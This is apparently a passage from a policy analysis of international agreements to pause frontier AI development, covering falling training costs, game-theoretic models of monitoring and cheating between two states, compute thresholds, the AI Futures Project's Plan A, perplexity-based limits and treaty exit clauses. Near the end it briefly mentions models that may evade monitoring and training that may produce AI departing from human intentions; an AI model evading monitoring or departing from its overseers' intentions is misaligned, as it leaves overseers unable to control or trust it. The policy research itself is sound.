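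By this formula, ten times as much labour with the same compute would make progress 3.5 times as fast. In the earlier example of frozen experiments, the extra labour would bring the cost of the billion-dollar run down to $10 million in 4.8 years instead of 7.2. It would also roughly cancel a 90% cut in research compute. These results assume the tenfold increase began with the pause. If AI was already doing the work, the measured rates for recent years include some of its effect.

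The models would need chips to run on, but a pause in training would free many. The models could write and test code, improve training data and design experiments too small to need a large cluster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were also quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research. A state limited to public models should still expect less help than Anthropic gets. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from the company's unreleased models.

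Efficiency gains could also, in principle, speed up further gains, because a more efficient model can do more research with the same chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research with fixed amounts of compute and human labour, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. For progress to keep accelerating, efficiency and capability must improve together. Tadepalli defines efficiency as the work an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability as the share of research tasks it can perform.

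A pause that kept models from learning new research tasks would therefore make runaway progress much less likely. People would still have to do whatever the existing models could not, which would limit the pace. Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) adds that automated researchers may have small experiment budgets, while breakthroughs like the transformer pay off only at large scale. But a pause might not keep capability fixed. If the agreement allowed small training runs, better methods could eventually make those runs produce more capable automated researchers.

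### Better chips without a race

Chips would keep improving unless the agreement limited their production, because customers would still want faster and cheaper ones for existing AI services, video games and scientific calculations. Heim and Pilz found that chips improved by a factor of 1.4 a year over a period mostly before the boom in language models, so that rate doesn't depend on a race between AI companies. Barnett cites a slightly lower factor of 1.3. Without any progress in algorithms, the cost of the billion-dollar run would fall to $10 million after 13.7 years at the higher rate and 17.6 at the lower.

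A halt at the frontier might change these rates somewhat. Chip companies would have less money for development if AI companies bought fewer chips. Chip prices could also drop for a while if developers sold chips they no longer needed for training.

Cheaper chips would help research as well. If an agreement limited spending on experiments instead of the number of operations, the same budget would buy 1.4 times as many operations each year as the year before. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, with λ and β both equal to 1, efficiency would eventually improve at the same rate. Together, the two improvements would cut the cost of a fixed capability by about half each year, as long as chips kept improving.

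### Who stops

The estimates below are for a state with a capable laboratory and a training run that costs $1 billion when the agreement is signed. The first row uses the measured rates of 6-fold and 16-fold a year, and the other rows use the calculations above.

| Who stops | What still lowers the cost | Time to reach $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state | New methods, stronger models to copy, better chips | 1.5 to 2.2 years |
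| The leaders too | Limited experiments, research by existing models, better chips | About 5 to 7 years |
| The leaders, and most research | Better chips, a little research | About 11 to 14 years |

If only this state stops, costs should keep falling as fast as they do now, or faster if AI keeps accelerating the leaders' research. Its own restraint would have little effect on how much it would cost to resume later. However, it would lose practice and need time to learn the methods others had invented since it stopped. Others' continued progress at the frontier would also limit its temptation to break the agreement.

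If the leaders stop training larger models but continue their research, the state has to wait longer, but what it is waiting for keeps its value. The wait could be shorter than the table shows if the state could learn a lot from methods the leaders had already developed, or if existing models could do most of the research. It could be longer if most of the remaining improvements needed large experiments.

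If an agreement also restricted research, the effect would depend on how strict the limits were. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend a smaller share of their compute on improving capabilities and keep serving customers. Their example cuts that share from 66% to 20%. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress would then continue at 58% of its former pace if researchers were as productive as before, or at 30% if their output fell in proportion to the compute. The larger slowdown could happen if AI models did most of the research and needed the same chips.

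The last row of the table assumes a much stricter limit that cuts the initial pace of algorithmic progress to a tenth. The cost of the run then takes 11.3 years to fall to $10 million, only slightly less time than with better chips alone. A state that cheated could make faster progress, since eight chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett examined. But it would have no published research to build on, and without large training runs it could not be sure that its discoveries would work at the frontier.

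## How long an agreement can hold while computing capacity grows

An agreement may stop countries from training stronger models but let them keep adding chips to their data centres. A country with more chips could resume development faster if it broke the agreement, leaving its rival less time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this affects two countries that have agreed to pause, one somewhat behind the other.

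### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

In the model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work, closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. The follower's monthly progress is therefore

*a* + δ*G*

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability and δ is the share that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*₀,

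catch-up time = ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*) ÷ δ

Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. The follower is about six months behind, and it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If the speed of the follower's own research stays constant, these figures imply that it initially closes the gap at 16.7% a month, with 13.3 points coming from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. After six months, when the initial rate would have closed the gap, 31% of it remains. The follower needs another six months to close the rest, mostly through its own research.

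Diffusion thus supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress, or 81% in the full model, where better AI also speeds up research. Nobody has measured this share. It follows from the two figures, which are judgments, and it changes with them. It would be 94% if the follower were four months behind and 58% if it were eight.

A leader could therefore stop on its own for up to a year before the follower overtook it. Protecting its methods would give it a little more time. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

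### Why the time to respond shrinks

If both countries stop and comply, the gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of that capacity. A country that resumed research a year into the pause could therefore work twice as fast as at the start, though it would learn from the leader no faster than before.

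In the formula, doubling *a* cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and a second doubling cuts it to 5.1. The full model gives 8.6 months after one year of pause and 5.7 after two.

In Powell's theory of war, described earlier, one state grows visibly stronger than another. Here, a government that watched only the gap in capability would see no change, and it might keep an inspection standard that no longer worked. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret advance would find it in time at the start of the pause, but a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

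### What monitoring has to achieve

To find out how long both countries would want to continue, Gan gives each of them the same payoffs.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The figures assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that full control of the most powerful AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead. If both pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and pausing subtracts 0.2, so each receives 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the risk is 40% and development subtracts 0.8, so each receives 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other does, so both advance and end up with 1.0.

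Monitoring changes this if it catches cheating early enough. A country that catches its rival cheating resumes development, because racing is worth more to it than waiting (1.0 compared with 0.6), and the cheater's payoff also falls back to 1.0. A potential cheater therefore gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. Complying is at least as good if the chance of being caught in time is 32% or more.

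How much monitoring that takes depends on the response window, the time in which a discovery still helps. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window is *w* months. Then

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

which reaches 32% when *m* = 0.383/*w*. A window half as long needs twice as much monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and it will not spend more than that on inspections. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

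In the example, monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and a country that makes a discovery can restart immediately, so the window equals the time the follower needs to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
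| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for them.

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in the example would cost more than cooperation is worth even on the first day.

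### How far the date moves

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring, the speed of the response and how similar the two countries are.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
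| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower, six months behind, has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. By month 31.8, the follower could no longer overtake the leader before both were due to restart, so the game no longer applies and cooperation does not break down at that point.

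Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. Gan simulates a 36-month pause in which the follower matches the leader's safety work and finds that the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third. Applying that reduction to the 10% risk in the example raises the payoff from cooperating to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring becomes more valuable, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

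Similar countries have less time. A follower with the leader's computing capacity relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap narrows, so it needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries are exactly equal, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, and an agreement can work only if a small lead is useless. In the example, the agreement can't begin if a six-month lead is decisive.

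These dates are not forecasts for a real treaty. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The results also change sharply when the risks from the underlying simulation replace the invented ones. In that simulation, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At the start of the pause, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research eventually makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop almost at once.

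The assumed growth in computing capacity, fourfold a year, is also faster than the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Using the slower rate in the simple formula for catch-up time moves the closing date from about month 17 to month 24. Another assumption is that a follower gains a decisive advantage merely by passing the leader's frozen position. In the full model, even if the leader waited out the whole pause while the follower raced, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts, in month 39.6. If building such AI first is what matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

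The finding that time runs short as chips accumulate is more robust than any of the dates. It applies to two powers that restrain each other and share the benefit of lower risk. A third state that stays out of frontier AI in return for recurring payments has different reasons to comply, and the model does not show how long it would keep complying. More chips would also shorten that state's path to the frontier.

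### What inspectors would learn

The monitoring cost in the model covers only resources, such as inspectors and equipment. Gan notes that this leaves out Coe and Vaynman's 2020 explanation of why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms. A country has to open itself to inspection to prove that it is complying, and what the other side learns may threaten its security. A country may therefore refuse inspections that it could easily afford.

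In the example, monitoring costs 27 per unit, and no agreement can begin if it costs more than 47. Security worries equivalent to about three quarters of the original cost would therefore be enough to prevent one. AI inspections could easily raise such worries, since a data centre may serve the armed forces as well as a company's customers. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

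### Compute limits and how they decay

Scher and colleagues try to keep monitoring simple in their draft agreement by counting computation. The draft sets low limits, 10^24 operations for the ban and 10^22 for approval, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives several reasons for them. The most basic is that developers can count the operations before they train a model but can measure its abilities only afterward, when it may be too late to contain it.

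Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can use small experiments to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but only if methods and data stay the same, and they cannot tell from this what the model will be able to do. The institute compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It also expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and methods would improve in the meantime.

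One argument for higher limits is that they are easier to enforce. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave this argument less weight but conceded that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s, the largest size the draft would leave unmonitored.

A fixed limit also allows more capability as methods improve. The table shows how far the parties would have to lower the 10^24 limit to keep capability at its level on the day of signing. The last column uses the earlier example of frozen experiments.

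| Years after signing | Limit needed if efficiency triples each year | Limit needed if experiments are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

With threefold progress, by the third year one H100 running at top speed could complete the necessary computation in 14 months. After 4.2 years, the limit would have to be below 10^22, a level at which the draft does not require approval. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which may be impossible and which they consider undesirable even if it is possible.

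Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. A single invention might undermine the limits without the warning that steady progress would give. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors could not enforce a research ban by counting chips, since about half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s. Scher and colleagues would instead rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also treat any new method in an approved training run as evidence of forbidden research.

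Without a ban on large runs, a fixed threshold would leave regulators with far more models to examine, while increasingly capable models fell below it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed a fixed threshold by the end of 2028.

In Gan's model, the growth of computing capacity alone shortens the catch-up time, so research restrictions would not stop the decline. Under the draft, companies could keep making chips as long as authorities tracked the chips. If the parties froze the total stock instead, the catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months throughout the pause.

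### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach to chips. Its recommended course of action, Plan A, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

In the scenario, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Each declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and research is open to scrutiny. The two countries pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Before the pause, AI is meant to improve mainly through more computation, while the agreement holds back progress in algorithms. Computation is easier to control because inspectors can count chips, whereas nobody can withdraw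 a method once it is published.

The growing stock of chips makes the five-year pause difficult to sustain. If the pause began with a catch-up time of 12 months and capacity kept doubling every six months, the catch-up time would fall to less than a month by the end, according to the simple formula. Open research would shorten it further by making the two countries more alike. However, the countries would have had six years of inspections before the pause began, and monitoring might have become much cheaper. Gan concludes that the plan's success depends on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety commitments.

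In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader raised a related worry, that researchers would find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another pointed out that such a discovery would matter more under Plan A than in a world with fewer chips, because so much hardware would be ready to use it. The first reader wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, as they do with nuclear weapons research. Others replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Also, if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other's knowledge.

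A variant from the same discussion, "Plan A*", would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, though more slowly. Its proponent thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. It would lengthen the response window in Gan's model, but any compute limit would still become less effective as algorithms improve. How quickly that happens depends partly on what share of algorithmic progress requires large experiments. One commenter estimated about 90%, close to the 88% of progress that Gundlach and colleagues traced to two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

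In December 2026, Anthropic's disclosure that most of its recent models took under 10^26 operations led to a new objection to Plan A. According to backslashN, publishing new methods under the plan would be safe only because authorities would be watching every cluster large enough to use them, and that safeguard fails if unmonitored clusters are also large enough. A forum user, 2001zhaozhao, agreed that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed and that the pause would have to be shorter. The user also took the disclosure as a sign that better algorithms, which Plan A would require developers to share, are easier to find than people had thought. Vladimir Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require.

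The objection weakens Plan A but does not defeat it. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed would still need a year to complete 10^26 operations, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a site of that size. If the planners had assumed that such a model took ten times as much computation, they would lose about two years of their margin with threefold yearly progress, or ten months at the 16-fold rate that MIRI measured for followers.

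### Limits on loss or capability

A limit defined by what a model can do would not weaken as training became more efficient. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes something close to this. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. They would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

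Developers can forecast perplexity from smaller experiments, so they would usually know in advance whether a run was likely to cross the limit. Kaplan, Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks in this one, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first, described earlier, is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

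The second drawback is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the model scored worse on the measurement without becoming less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text. They think such limits would be useful alongside other measures but, if used alone, worse than other proposals.

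Kaplan's third concern is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also raised the possibility that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and might then advance quickly as soon as the limit rose.

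Kaplan would therefore also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That speedup directly affects how fast costs fall.

These proposals are for companies that publish their own results, and rival governments would find them harder to rely on. An inspector can count chips without the owner's help, but measuring a model requires access to it, and a country that had trained one secretly would not offer it for testing. The parties could use a capability limit to tell when their compute limit had become too loose, but it could hardly replace counting chips. The temptation to break the agreement would also remain, because the capability limit would stay the same while the cost of crossing it fell.

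### Review and exit

The parties would need to revisit an agreement regularly because both the threat and the right limits would change. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. These treaties dealt mainly with what happens if one state wants to leave.

The simplest solution is a fixed term, after which the parties vote on an extension. Everyone can tell when the term has expired, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race. The parties could instead wait for a council of experts to declare AI development safe, though a government might not accept the council's view of the risks. Finke recommends combining the two by keeping the limits in force for a fixed period, then having an organisation founded at the start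 set the conditions for relaxing them.

Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The notice period is meant to let the signatories stay ahead if an outsider acquires enough chips to reach the agreed limit. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. But a fixed notice period becomes less adequate as chips accumulate. In Gan's example, the follower could catch up in about four and a half months by the middle of the third year. A state that gave notice would have to wait four of those months before resuming, and a state that had already resumed in secret could almost catch up in that time.

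A fixed term could also keep the agreement within the period when monitoring is affordable. Near the end of a pause, the follower no longer has time to overtake the leader by advancing secretly, because the leader is about to restart anyway. With the payoffs in the example, a pause of up to about 26 months would reach this stage before monitoring became too expensive. The 36-month pause would leave about a year in which cheating could succeed and neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter it.

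Renewing a short pause would start the second term with a shorter catch-up time, because the chips built during the first term would still exist. If the second term began after 24 months, the catch-up time would be 5.7 months instead of 12. Monitoring would have to be about 17% cheaper than at the original signing for the countries to agree to a second term, and cheaper still for them to keep to it until the end. The prospect of further renewals might discourage cheating, since a country that expects to gain from cooperation for many years has more to lose, but the model does not include that effect.
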